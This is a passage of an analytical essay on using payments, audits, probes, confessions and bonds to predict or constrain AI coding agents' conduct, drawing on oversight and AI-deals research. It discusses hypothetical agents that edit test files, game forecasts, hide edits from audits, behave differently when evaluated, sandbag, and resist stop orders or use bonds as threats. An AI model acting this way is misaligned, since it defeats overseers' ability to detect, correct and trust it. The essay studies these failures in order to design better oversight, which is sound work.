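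The company would have to compare the agent's conduct between batches, as well as the accuracy of its forecasts. It could also withhold the forecast and the payment rule from the acting instance in half the batches. If the forecasts were much more accurate when that instance could see them, the agent would probably be making them come true.

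## Can overseers rely on staked self-forecasts?

An overseer is whoever has to notice and stop an AI system's misconduct, such as the engineer responsible for the coding agent. The company can plan around any forecast that comes true, even if the agent made it come true, but the engineer needs to know how the agent behaves when it isn't rewarded for being predictable.

### What an overseer could gain

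A self-forecast would be most useful as a warning about situations that the company can't test. Long tasks with many tools are expensive to stage, and some misconduct is too rare to show up in a trial. If an agent edits the test files in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that it won't do so in a trial of 1,000 tasks. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) notes that a well-trained model's unsafe outputs may not appear under any feasible sampling budget. If the agent could predict that it was likely to edit the tests when a deadline was close, the engineer could use that forecast to decide which tasks to check.

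The company can't settle stakes on forecasts about these situations, because it has no outcome to score. It can only pay for forecasts about tasks it can observe and hope that the accuracy carries over. The evidence so far is discouraging, since when Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behavior, the gains did not transfer broadly from one kind of behavior to another.

Self-forecasts could also help overseers choose which tasks to audit when they can't audit them all. Suppose the engineer can inspect 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the agent edits the tests in five of them. Inspecting 100 tasks at random would catch 0.5 edits on average. Inspecting the 100 tasks where the agent forecast the highest chance of an edit would catch four, if four of the five edits are in that group. But an agent that wants to avoid inspection would then have a reason to give its riskiest tasks low forecasts.

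The engineer could limit this by choosing 80 tasks by forecast and 20 at random from the other 920. A task with a low forecast then has about a 2% chance of being inspected. If the company pays only for inspected tasks, it has to multiply the payment for each of the 20 randomly chosen tasks by 46, so that the agent can't change its average payment by changing which tasks the engineer inspects.

Forecasts also leave a record that shows when a model misdescribes itself. If an agent forecasts no edits for ten months in a row but makes some every month, the engineer can stop relying on its denials. The record won't show why the forecasts were wrong, because, as Blandfort and Pawar point out, a model can give the same answers whether it is making them up, relying on a sincere but secondhand picture of itself, or consistently deceiving. The company can keep this record without paying for accuracy.

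### How the payment can spoil the evidence

Paying an agent for accurate forecasts can give it a reason to commit misconduct that it has forecast. Suppose the agent forecasts a 90% chance that it will edit at least one test file this month. If it hasn't edited any by the last day, a single edit would raise its payment by $1.60 under the quadratic rule, at a dollar a point. Forecasts of monthly totals can create the same incentive. If the company deducts $1 for each edit above or below the forecast, an agent that forecast five edits and has made three gains $2 by making two more.

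The company can avoid this by scoring each task separately under the 2p − p² rule and counting a task without edits as a success. A task without edits then never pays less than one with edits, whatever the agent forecast.

An agent can also narrow its behavior to become predictable. Suppose it asks an engineer for help whenever its instructions are unclear, which happens in 30% of its tasks, and the company pays for a forecast of how often it will ask. Under the quadratic rule, the agent earns more if it never asks and forecasts 0%, but then it has to guess what the unclear instructions mean. Pres and colleagues warn that training for consistency may similarly discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

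*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* shows how a predictor can narrow the range of what it predicts. In a simulation, recommendation systems learned to predict what users would click. When the researchers added an outer stage of training that repeatedly copied the best-performing systems, the users' interests changed earlier, faster and by more. An overseer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

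Audits create a different problem when they miss misconduct, because the company then scores it as good conduct. Suppose the agent edits the tests in 100 of 1,000 tasks, and audits catch half of the edits without raising any false alarms. The company records 50 edits, so the forecast that earns the most is 5%, although the true rate is 10%. That forecast matches the company's record, so an engineer who compares the two won't discover the other 50 edits. In general, if audits catch a share d of the violations, the forecast that earns the most is d times the true rate.

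Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show that a principal who knows the error rates of its audits can restore the reward for honesty. With the audits above, the correction works out as follows, where S is the ordinary quadratic score for the forecast:

payment if the audit finds an edit = 2 × S(edit) − S(no edit)

payment if the audit finds nothing = S(no edit)

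Audits catch an edit half the time, so the average payment for a task with an edit is S(edit), just as it would be if audits caught everything. For the whole batch, the payments are:

| Forecast | Payment without the correction | Payment with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $905 | $815 |
| 10% | $900 | $820 |

The correction depends on an accurate error rate, and the agent may be able to change that rate. If the agent learns to hide its edits and audits catch only a quarter of them, the corrected rule again pays the most for a forecast of 5%. The engineer can estimate the error rate by planting edits and counting how many the auditors find, but the agent's own edits may be harder to find than the planted ones. Liu and Chen also develop a version that uses other forecasters' reports instead of audits. It assumes that the forecasters' errors are independent, but copies of one model would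 probably miss the same things.

An agent may also behave differently when it knows someone is scoring its forecast. Suppose it edits the tests in 5% of ordinary tasks, but never when its instructions mention the payment. If the instructions in every scored batch mention the payment, a forecast of 0% will be accurate in those batches even though it is wrong for ordinary tasks.

The engineer can't rule this out by reading the agent's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

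To study this kind of silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognized an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. On harmful requests from HarmBench, the model produced the sign 5% of the time when its instructions only named the model, and 94% of the time when they also said that the interaction was an evaluation. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity using three families of methods, but none was reliable, even though this model relied on obvious cues.

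The company can at least make scored tasks hard to recognize by choosing them at random after the agent has finished and leaving the payment out of the agent's instructions. An agent that suspects any task might be scored then has no reason to behave better on some tasks than on others, unless it can guess which ones the company can check.

### Separating the forecaster from the work

Researchers worked on a related problem before language models became common. They considered an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, and worried that it would choose answers that make themselves come true. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes to remove that incentive by letting a random event decide whether anyone will see the answer. If nobody sees it, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If people do see it, the oracle earns nothing. The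 reward is therefore

reward = I × accuracy

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The oracle can't gain from readers' reactions, because it earns nothing when it has readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the same explanation in terms of cause and effect. The actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

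The oracle design is well suited to warnings because it scores only forecasts that nobody acted on. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. Suppose the agent forecasts a 30% chance that it will edit the tests tomorrow, and the engineer then locks the files. No edits will occur, so ordinary scoring would penalize the agent for a useful warning.

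A coding agent can influence the result through its work as well as its forecast, so the company has to hide the forecast from both people and the copy that does the work. It also has to freeze the working copy so that payments for accuracy never change how it behaves. The forecasting and working copies must not share memory, files or messages, though copies of one model may still settle on the same plan without communicating.

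Hiding forecasts also has drawbacks. If the company hides one batch in 20, it has to multiply the payment by 20 to keep the average stake the same, and it can't act on the warnings in the hidden batch. If those warnings might be about something as harmful as deleting a customer's database, the company should run the hidden batches where the agent can do little harm, but the agent may then realize it is being tested.

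A simpler method is to measure the behavior before asking about it. The company runs the agent on a batch of tasks, seals the results, and asks a fresh instance to forecast them. The forecaster can't steer results that already exist. The model must stay the same between the measurement and the question, and the forecaster must not have seen the results. Because the method only covers behavior that the company can measure, the company learns nothing new about that behavior from the forecasts, but it does learn whether the agent's forecasts deserve any attention.

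To improve forecasts, the company can train only the forecasting, as Pres and colleagues did when they trained a model's explanations and penalized changes in its behavior. This is easier with a separate forecaster. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains one to read a single record of a model's reasoning and estimate how consistent the model would be if it ran again and how it would respond to changed inputs. Measuring these directly takes dozens to hundreds of new runs for each input. The researchers do those runs only once, to produce training data.

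Such a forecaster cannot control the behavior, but the incentive to be predictable can return if the company later keeps whichever agents the forecaster predicts best. *Hidden Incentives* tested a remedy for this kind of selection by rotating learners among copies of their environment so that none benefits from its own influence. This method worked in two very simple tests but not in a simulation of recommendation systems.

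### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried rewarding a model for honesty about work it has already finished. After answering a request, the model writes a second output, called a confession, listing what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. The model that confessed keeps any reward it earned for the original answer, even if it cheated to get it.

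Barak and colleagues allow for a judge that is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so it earns more reward on average by cheating. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest one earns more reward on average if the judge can verify it more than half the time. A model that has cheated can usually show how it did so, which makes an admission easy to check.

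One experiment tested this reasoning with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

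Training also made models more likely to state plainly that misconduct had caused them to fail an objective, though the results varied between tests. Confessions appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to score low enough to be deployed, which an overseer would especially want to know.

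The company could borrow one feature of this method by rewarding forecasts separately from task performance. An agent that admits a 20% chance of editing the tests shouldn't lose work or pay for the admission. But the separation is weaker for forecasts than for confessions, because the agent can still change its behavior to match a forecast, while a confession comes after the work is finished.

A reward for confessions could still affect a model's future work if the developer uses it to train more than the confession. A judge may find it easier to verify that a model edited a test than that it didn't, in which case the model could earn more by editing a test and then admitting it. The developer should also avoid using confessions to score forecasts, because a model that forecast no edits would then gain by denying any it made.

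Confessions can't replace forecasts, since they report misconduct only after it has happened. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly when asked about a problem but not raise one that nobody thought to ask about. They also found that models failed to confess more often when they had misunderstood a task than when they had misbehaved on purpose.

### Comparing the forecast with an outside analyst's

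The company should compare every self-forecast with one from an analyst, such as a different model, that has the same information but no part in the work. This shows whether the self-forecast adds anything to what the analyst can predict. Self-forecasts from current models mostly don't, judging by Blandfort and Pawar's study, in which an analyst predicted models' behavior from their records better than the models did.

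The comparison matters more when money is involved, because a payment needs a precise definition of the event, and a more precise definition can make self-forecasts worse. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a fuller description of how a behavior would be measured, without showing them the test items. For the test that rewards wrong exam answers, the description defined the behavior as picking the wrong answer for points. A Gemini model's average self-forecast fell from 75% to 0%, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 44% to 8%. On tests of using forbidden tools, five of six models forecast 0% in every condition, even after reading a full description of how the pressure would increase.

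An analyst can also run small trials instead of asking anyone for a forecast. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios from a brief description of each evaluation, then watched how the tested models behaved in them. Across all nine evaluations this worked poorly, with an average correlation of 0.14 between behavior in the new scenarios and behavior in the actual evaluations. But for the scenarios involving blackmail, leaks or worse, the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.19 for the models' own forecasts.

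Copying the real scenarios more closely made the trials less informative. When the writer saw the exact prompts, the correlation for the blackmail scenarios fell to 0.27. The new versions reproduced details such as the email inbox but seldom the pressure that led models to misbehave. An engineer who can't test the real situation may learn more from a rough version built around the difficult decision than from a faithful copy of the setting. This result comes from only one evaluation of seven models.

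### Predicting behavior from internal activations

A developer can also predict a model's behavior without asking it for a forecast. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict, before a model wrote its first word, what it would do.

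For most of their experiments, they used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, from layer 18 of 32, and then let it respond. Each example paired these activations with the behavior that followed, such as answering a question or declining to. The probe learned to predict the behavior from the activations. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough.

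A probe is more accurate on some prompts than on others, so Ashok and May let it make a prediction only when it was confident. On a separate set of examples, they looked for the lowest confidence threshold t that satisfied

correct predictions with confidence of at least t ÷ all predictions with confidence of at least t ≥ 0.9

Below the threshold, the probe makes no prediction and the model continues. The method should keep its accuracy on new prompts if they resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

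For 83% of the prompts in a set of harmful and harmless requests, the probes made a confident prediction about whether the model would refuse. For two sets of questions, some of them unanswerable, they made confident predictions in 44% and 15% of cases. Their confident predictions were right more than 90% of the time. The probes could also predict the final answer a model would reach after writing out its reasoning. Using those predictions to skip the reasoning cut computation by 65% on average across 27 datasets and lowered accuracy by no more than 1.4 percentage points.

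The published version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* adds that an early warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. Jailbreaking means tricking a model into complying with a request it should refuse.

A probe needs no stake, so it gives the model no financial reason to steer its behavior toward a forecast. But the probes were close to chance at predicting whether an answer would be wrong, and they did worse when outputs were longer. These limits matter for a coding agent, which may decide to edit a test an hour into a task, long after it has read the prompt. A target of 90% accuracy also means little for rare misconduct. If the agent edits the tests in 5 of 1,000 tasks, a probe that never predicts an edit is right 99.5% of the time. The developer would have to measure separately how many edits the probe detects and how many false alarms it raises.

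Some methods describe a model's activations in sentences, which are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. Bai's *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* compares two of these methods with models' self-reports. One trains a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. The other trains a model to describe activations in enough detail to reconstruct them from the description. The two methods and the self-reports often disagreed. When a judge extracted predictions about a story from the second method's descriptions, 39% were wrong. These were small models writing fiction, so the exact figure may not apply to a leading coding agent.

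Reading activations also requires access to the model's internals. The agent's developer has that access, but a company that rents the agent over the internet usually doesn't, so it would have to rely on its own tests and an outside analyst.

### When a self-forecast should count

An overseer should treat admissions and denials differently. Suppose half of all agents sometimes edit tests and half never do. Every agent that never edits tests forecasts a 0% chance of doing so, but so do 90% of the agents that sometimes edit them. A 0% forecast then raises the probability that an agent never edits tests from 50% to only about 53%, while any higher forecast shows that the agent sometimes does. Real admissions are less conclusive, because an agent may be describing AI assistants in general or exaggerating to earn a payment, but they can still justify an inspection.

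For example, the analyst might forecast edits in 5% of tasks with contradictory tests. If the agent forecasts 20%, the engineer should inspect more of those tasks. If the agent forecasts 0%, the engineer should keep the analyst's 5% and inspect as many tasks as before, because reducing inspections would give the agent a reason to always forecast 0%.

Overseers can rely more on a self-forecast when the agent has repeatedly predicted sealed results better than the analyst for the same kind of behavior. This is most plausible for short replies and clear requests, such as those for which Gondil found that models could usually predict their own refusals. Success on these does not justify trusting a forecast about a two-hour repair. To use self-forecasts for long tasks, the company needs a separate record for them, built using audits with a known error rate and an acting copy that never sees the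 forecast.

The company should ignore the agent's forecast of good conduct when deciding whether to remove a safeguard, such as human review of code before the agent merges it. The agent may gain from the decision, and the evidence so far gives little reason to think that its denial of future misconduct is more than a standard answer. The company should also ignore such a forecast in a situation unlike any it has measured, even if the agent offers to stake a large sum. If the forecast is wrong there, the company may never find out, and the agent would then keep its stake.

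## Can a stake make an AI system's promise credible?

An overseer wants to know how an agent behaves when it has no reason to make its forecast come true, whereas someone relying on a promise wants the agent to have that reason. Suppose a contractor's coding agent promises a client that it will leave the test files alone, and it loses a deposit if it edits one. The deposit is meant to influence what the agent does, and the client doesn't need to know what the agent would have done without it.

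### How a forfeit makes a promise believable

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom to choose. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he merely says he won't pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe that he won't pay it.

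The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer can't cancel it. Schelling also points out that the seller can get around it by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party collects nothing if the house sells at that price, so it does better to accept. The buyer can make this harder by betting with many people.

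A deposit that backs a promise has the same weakness. Suppose a charity will receive the $50 deposit if the agent edits a test, and the edit is worth $40 to the agent. The agent could offer the charity $5 to cancel the arrangement. The charity gets nothing from an agent that keeps its promise, so it would gain by agreeing. Only the client should be able to release the agent, as with an ordinary promise.

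### How large the bond must be

An agent that cares only about its average gain will keep its promise if

chance of detection × bond > gain from breaking the promise

If the agent gains $40 from an edit and the client detects 80% of edits, the bond must be more than $50, because 80% of $50 is $40. If the client detects only 10%, the bond must be more than $400. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested were risk-averse, and a somewhat smaller bond should deter a similar agent.

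The formula assumes that the agent keeps its $40 even when the client catches it. If the client can take the gain back, the agent profits only from the 20% of edits that go undetected, or $8 on average, and any bond above $10 is enough. False alarms raise the required bond. If the agent keeps its gain but the client wrongly accuses an honest agent 5% of the time, the bond must exceed 40/(0.80 − 0.05), or about $53, and an honest agent loses about $2.67 per promise on average.

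Someone who posts a bond doesn't have to bear its full cost. Abramowicz and Ayres (2010), in *Compensating Commitments*, imagine a dieter who wants to lose thirty pounds in a year. The chance of success is 10% with nothing at stake and 40% with $10,000 at stake. A 60% chance of forfeiting $10,000 would cost the dieter $6,000 on average, but the dieter can recover up to that amount by selling a third party the right to collect the forfeit. The sale doesn't weaken the incentive, because the dieter keeps the buyer's payment whatever happens and still loses the $10,000 by failing.

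A bet can produce the same incentive. If the dieter loses $4,000 by failing and receives $6,000 by succeeding, success is still worth $10,000 more than failure. This matters for AI systems because they usually own nothing they could deposit. The client can instead promise the agent $50 for leaving the tests alone and withhold the payment if it finds that the agent edited them. The agent then has as much to lose as it would with a $50 deposit.

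### Markets as commitment devices

A prediction market can supply the other side of such a bet. Beeminder encourages people to try markets on their own behavior, and notes that publicly forecasting what you will do changes how likely you are to do it. Someone may be 75% likely to practice a language every day this year, but 90% likely after forecasting it in public, and announcing the 90% may change the probability again. Betting on success raises it further.

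Suppose the agent pays 60 cents each for 100 contracts that pay $1 if it leaves the tests alone this month. It will end up with either $100 or nothing, so the contracts give it the same incentive as a $100 bond. Traders who see the purchase should raise the price. If the agent had to pay 95 cents a contract, it would still have $100 at stake, and the client could read the price as the traders' estimate of how likely the agent is to keep its promise. Abramowicz and Ayres suggest that an auction could set the stake. The promisor would name a goal and a desired probability of success, and the bids would show the smallest stake that bidders thought sufficient.

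A market position is easy to undo, though. The agent could sell its contracts at 95 cents the day before it edits a test, and lose almost none of its money. The market would have to lock the agent's position until the month ends.

The agent's contracts also need sellers, who gain if the agent breaks its promise. In one of Beeminder's early auctions, a woman staked $600 on a weight-loss goal, and her mother bought half of the right to collect the money if she failed. The daughter did not fail, but if she had, her mother would have received $300. A mother is unlikely to sabotage her daughter's diet for $300, but an anonymous trader might well send the agent tasks that tempt it to edit the tests. No trader has this motive if the agent instead makes a deposit that goes to charity when it breaks its promise.

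### Do deposits change what people do?

People who stake money on their goals are often determined to begin with, so their successes are weak evidence that the stake helped. A randomized trial gives better evidence. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports one involving 2,000 smokers and a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 781 of the smokers, chosen at random, an account that accepted deposits for six months but allowed no withdrawals. The account holders then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest, and the bank gave everyone else's money to charity.

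Only 83 smokers signed up. They deposited about 550 pesos ($11) on average, which was roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what they would have spent on cigarettes in those six months.

A year after the offer, the bank gave a surprise test to all the smokers it could find, with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer, whether or not they had signed up, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those in a control group. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, depending on how the researchers counted people who didn't take the test. Because the comparison included everyone who had received the offer, the determination of those who signed up can't explain the difference.

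The deposits evidently helped, but anyone who relied on these promises would usually have been disappointed. Before signing, 74% of the account holders said they would quit within six months, but only about 35% passed the six-month test. One woman who passed, and who worked in a bar full of smokers, said fear of losing her savings had helped her resist. She started smoking again some months after she got the money back.

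The trial also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the visits, because a bank employee visited most account holders every week to collect deposits. Account holders who passed had saved about 1,080 pesos on average, compared with about 277 for those who failed. But they chose the amounts themselves, so the difference doesn't show that larger deposits work better.

Some people may accept a stake mainly to impress others. *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* describes a field experiment in which participants could agree to give up money if they didn't follow through on an action. Significantly more agreed when their choice was public. A client should therefore pay more attention to the size of an agent's bond than to its willingness to post one.

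### Does the AI system care about the loss?

The smokers wanted their money back, but a coding agent may be indifferent to money, in which case no bond is large enough to make its promise credible. *The Agent Economy* (2026) observes that nobody can sue an AI agent and that it faces no meaningful consequence for breaking a contract beyond termination. It proposes holding the funds in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when set conditions are met. This makes the penalty certain but doesn't make the agent care about losing the money.

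Other stakes might matter more to an agent. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing resources, risk a public record that brings them future contracts, or have a third party hold their rewards in escrow until someone has verified the work. The paper leaves the detailed design to future research.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sets two minimal conditions for making a deal with an AI system. The system must behave better when offered the deal, and it must respond to whether people keep their side. Ants fail the second, because honey lures them but they are no warier the next time if someone takes it away. The client can check the first condition by randomly varying the bond across batches of tasks. If the agent edits as many tests with $500 at stake as with $5, the bond isn't restraining it.

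### Does the loss reach the instance that decides?

An instance that edits a test may finish its work hours before the client discovers the edit. The contractor or later instances then bear the loss. The bond can deter the edit only if the instance knows about the bond and cares about whoever would bear the loss.

*Making deals with early schemers*, a June 2025 proposal from Redwood Research, discusses how a developer could carry an agreement with a schemer from one conversation to the next. A schemer is an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The developer could add a summary of the agreement to every later prompt, or train the model on documents about it. Redwood Research thinks training is probably better, but is unsure how well either would work.

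The number of instances that must honor a deal depends on what the developer wants from it. As *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* explains, a single instance can reveal that a model has been hiding an ability, but a promise not to seize power is worth little unless nearly every instance keeps it, in every high-stakes setting and for a long time. Further training might also change the model's values, so the paper suggests short, renewable agreements.

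A promise not to edit test files also has to hold across many instances. If the first edit forfeits the whole deposit, the other instances have nothing left to lose, so the client should deduct a set amount for each edit.

### Can the agent escape under a new name?

Several blockchain standards now let software agents build a reputation and take paid work. ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, gives each agent a public identifier and a record of feedback from clients. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. Neither standard requires the identifier to be linked to a known person or company, so an agent that cheats can abandon its identifier and register another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about reputation systems in general.

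*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem. A good reputation attracts business, which makes the reputation worth keeping but also increases the amount of other people's money the agent could take. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes a share of the money it is handling and starts again with a damaged reputation or a new name. The market can also require the agent to post a stake proportional to the money it handles.

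If the agent considers only the current period, and good work costs it nothing extra, honesty pays better once the stake exceeds

(share it can take − fee − restart cost) ÷ (1 − cost of tying up each dollar staked)

where the stake and the terms in the first bracket are fractions of the money handled. Suppose the agent handles $1,000, can take half of it, earns a 5% fee and would spend $50 on starting again, and that each dollar staked costs it 2 cents. The stake must then be above 0.40/0.98 of the money handled, or about $408. If starting again costs nothing, the figure rises to about $459.

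An agent that expects plenty of future business needs a smaller stake if a lost reputation takes a long time to rebuild. Stakes also tie up honest agents' money, and Gatta and colleagues warn that this can affect how much effort those agents put into their work.

A lost deposit is harder to escape than a bad reputation, because an agent that takes a new name doesn't get the money back. But an agent could post a deposit under one name and let a copy with no deposit edit the tests. To prevent this, the client would have to make the deposit cover every copy that the same operator runs, which requires knowing who the operator is.

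### Will the other side pay?

The agent also needs to trust whoever holds its deposit. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of getting the money back after keeping its promise, it has half as much to lose by breaking the promise, so the bond would have to rise from $50 to $100. But a larger deposit is more tempting for the holder to keep, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that offers tend to become less credible as they grow.

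The holder of the stake is more trustworthy if it gains nothing from a breach. If the client received the forfeited money, it would have a reason to accuse the agent falsely. The bank in the smoking trial gave forfeited deposits to charity. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of software agents, locks a stake for each part of a job and splits any forfeited stake equally between a treasury and an insurance pool.

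AI systems have special reasons to doubt human promises. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that humans may struggle to make credible promises to AI systems because humans have so much control over them, and that this is a reason to sometimes refrain from lying to them. Even a genuine payment may be worth little to a system that can't legally own property, because humans could take it back.

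Redwood Research proposes paying AI systems through a foundation whose trustees represent their interests. In the central example, a misaligned model agrees to reveal its misalignment, report security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the developer donates money for the trustees to spend as the model wishes, within limits. Most of the money stays in escrow until people have better tools for checking whether the model kept the agreement. The model then has to trust the foundation more than the developer, but the delay makes the offer less attractive to a model that wants its reward soon.

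*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check quickly. For example, a developer could make an immediate, irreversible payment for a demonstration that a model has been underperforming on purpose. Buying honest effort on safety research is much harder, because people may not be able to judge the work for years.

Software can enforce some promises by blocking the forbidden action, so those promises don't require trust or a penalty. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that arranges a trip. The agent may spend at most 2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and disclose information only to the consulate. Before each action, it must supply a proof that the action meets these terms, and a small program blocks the action if the proof fails. The program releases the agent's payment once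 the agent proves that it has finished the job, and refunds the client if the deadline comes first.

The client could lock the test files to keep the agent from changing them. A lock works even if the agent has nothing to lose or someone has hijacked it. The client needs a bond only for conduct that it can detect afterward but can't prevent, such as misuse of data that the agent needs for its work.

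### Threats, mistakes and orders to stop

A bond can back a threat as easily as a promise. Schelling's house buyer used one to get the seller to accept a lower price. An AI agent could similarly post a bond that it forfeits if it finishes a job without first receiving broader permissions, and then tell the client that it can't afford to finish without them.

One answer is to enforce a bond only if the person it is meant to influence has accepted it. The house seller would have refused, while a client would gladly accept a bond against editing tests. But this rule doesn't protect outsiders. Two sellers' agents could post bonds against undercutting each other, and both sellers would accept because their customers would pay the higher prices.

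A bond can also hold an agent to a bad plan. Suppose the agent has staked $100 on moving a database by Friday, and on Thursday it discovers that the move would corrupt the records. It now loses $100 if it calls off the move, which gives it a reason to resist if the client orders it to stop.

The client can remove the agent's reason to resist a stop order by returning the deposit whenever it issues one. An agent might then provoke a stop order to get out of a promise, but that is less dangerous than resisting one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends that an agent get its principal's explicit approval before making irreversible or high-value commitments. It also suggests cancellation periods, though people can contest an agreement only at human speed.

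The size of the bond also affects when an agent keeps its promise. If a breach would cost the client $60 and the client detects 80% of breaches, a $75 bond makes the average forfeit equal to the harm. An agent that would gain $40 from a breach keeps its promise, while one that later finds it would gain $90 breaks it and risks losing the bond. Abramowicz and Ayres describe such commitments as making a course of action less attractive without ruling it out. This is an advantage when plans may turn out to be wrong, but a drawback for acts the client doesn't want at any price, such as deleting a customer's database.

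Agreements meant to last for decades are riskier, because the parties know so little when they make them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while both are uncertain. For example, insurers won't cover a house against a fire that has already happened. The paper is responding to a widely held view that people should put off long-term agreements until they know much more about the world after advanced AI. A one-month promise about test files mostly avoids the problem of long-term uncertainty.

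### Should the operator post the bond instead?

In most commercial work, the contractor seems a better party to bind than the AI agent. The contractor has money of its own, still exists after an instance has finished, and chooses the model, the instructions and the safeguards. If the contractor is bound, the client doesn't need to know what the agent values or whether the acting instance knows about the bond.

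A bond gives a contractor a financial reason to pay for safeguards. Suppose the agent edits the tests in 5 of 1,000 tasks, the client detects 80% of the edits, and each detected edit costs the contractor $50. The contractor expects to lose $200 per 1,000 tasks, so it saves money if it can prevent all the edits for less than that.

If a model is hiding an ability, a penalty on its developer may prompt the developer to search more thoroughly, but it gives the model no reason to reveal the ability. Redwood Research's proposal is meant for this situation. Agents on a blockchain may also have no identifiable operator, in which case a deposit posted in advance may be all a client can recover.

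## What rules bind people who bet on events they control, and would they fit AI systems?

Prediction exchanges and most sports forbid people from betting on events they can influence. US company law is more lenient, letting executives profit from their company's success but not bet on its failure. All these rules assume that the bettor is a single, identifiable person, which an AI system is not.

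### Players, owners and executives

Under Major League Baseball's Rule 21, players, umpires, and club and league officials who bet on a baseball game are banned for one year, or permanently if they have a duty to perform in that game. The rule makes no exception for betting on one's own team to win. Pete Rose accepted a permanent ban in 1989, when he managed the Cincinnati Reds. He later admitted betting on his team, but said he had always bet on it to win.

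A baseball manager who bets only on his own team to win can still hurt it, because he probably doesn't bet the same amount on every game. He could exhaust his best pitcher to win tonight's bet and lose the next two games as a result. A bookmaker can also learn something about a game from the manager's failure to bet on it, and can ask him for favors if he falls into debt. A coding agent with money on one client's tasks could similarly spend its computing time on those tasks and neglect other clients' work.

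In British horse racing, owners may bet on their own horses to win but not to lose, and jockeys may not bet on races at all.

Company insiders are in a similar position to the owner. Section 16 of the US Securities Exchange Act applies to a company's directors and officers, and anyone who owns more than 10% of a class of its shares. They can own shares, but they can't sell them short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. They must report most trades within two business days, and the company can claim any profit they make by buying and selling within six months. An executive can therefore have a large stake in an outcome they control, as long as it pays off when the company does well. These rules don't stop executives from inflating the company's results. Similarly, the main weakness of rewarding an AI system for measured success is that the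 system could inflate the measurements.

### Kalshi, Polymarket and the federal regulator

Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on events, is stricter than company law. Kalshi's *Prohibited trading* defines three groups as insiders. The first has access to important information before the public does. The second works for, or is affiliated with, the organization whose data settle the contract. The third consists of decision makers and anyone with "any influence, direct or indirect, on the outcome". People in the third group count as insiders even if they know nothing secret or are betting on success. Kalshi's *Blocked traders* adds that outside vendors help it screen new customers, and that it bars members of Congress and other politicians from the platform.

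Polymarket adopted a similar rule in March 2026. According to Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026), Polymarket's revised rulebook expressly forbids people from trading on events they can influence. A separate rule forbids trading on information in breach of a duty of trust, even if the trader got it secondhand.

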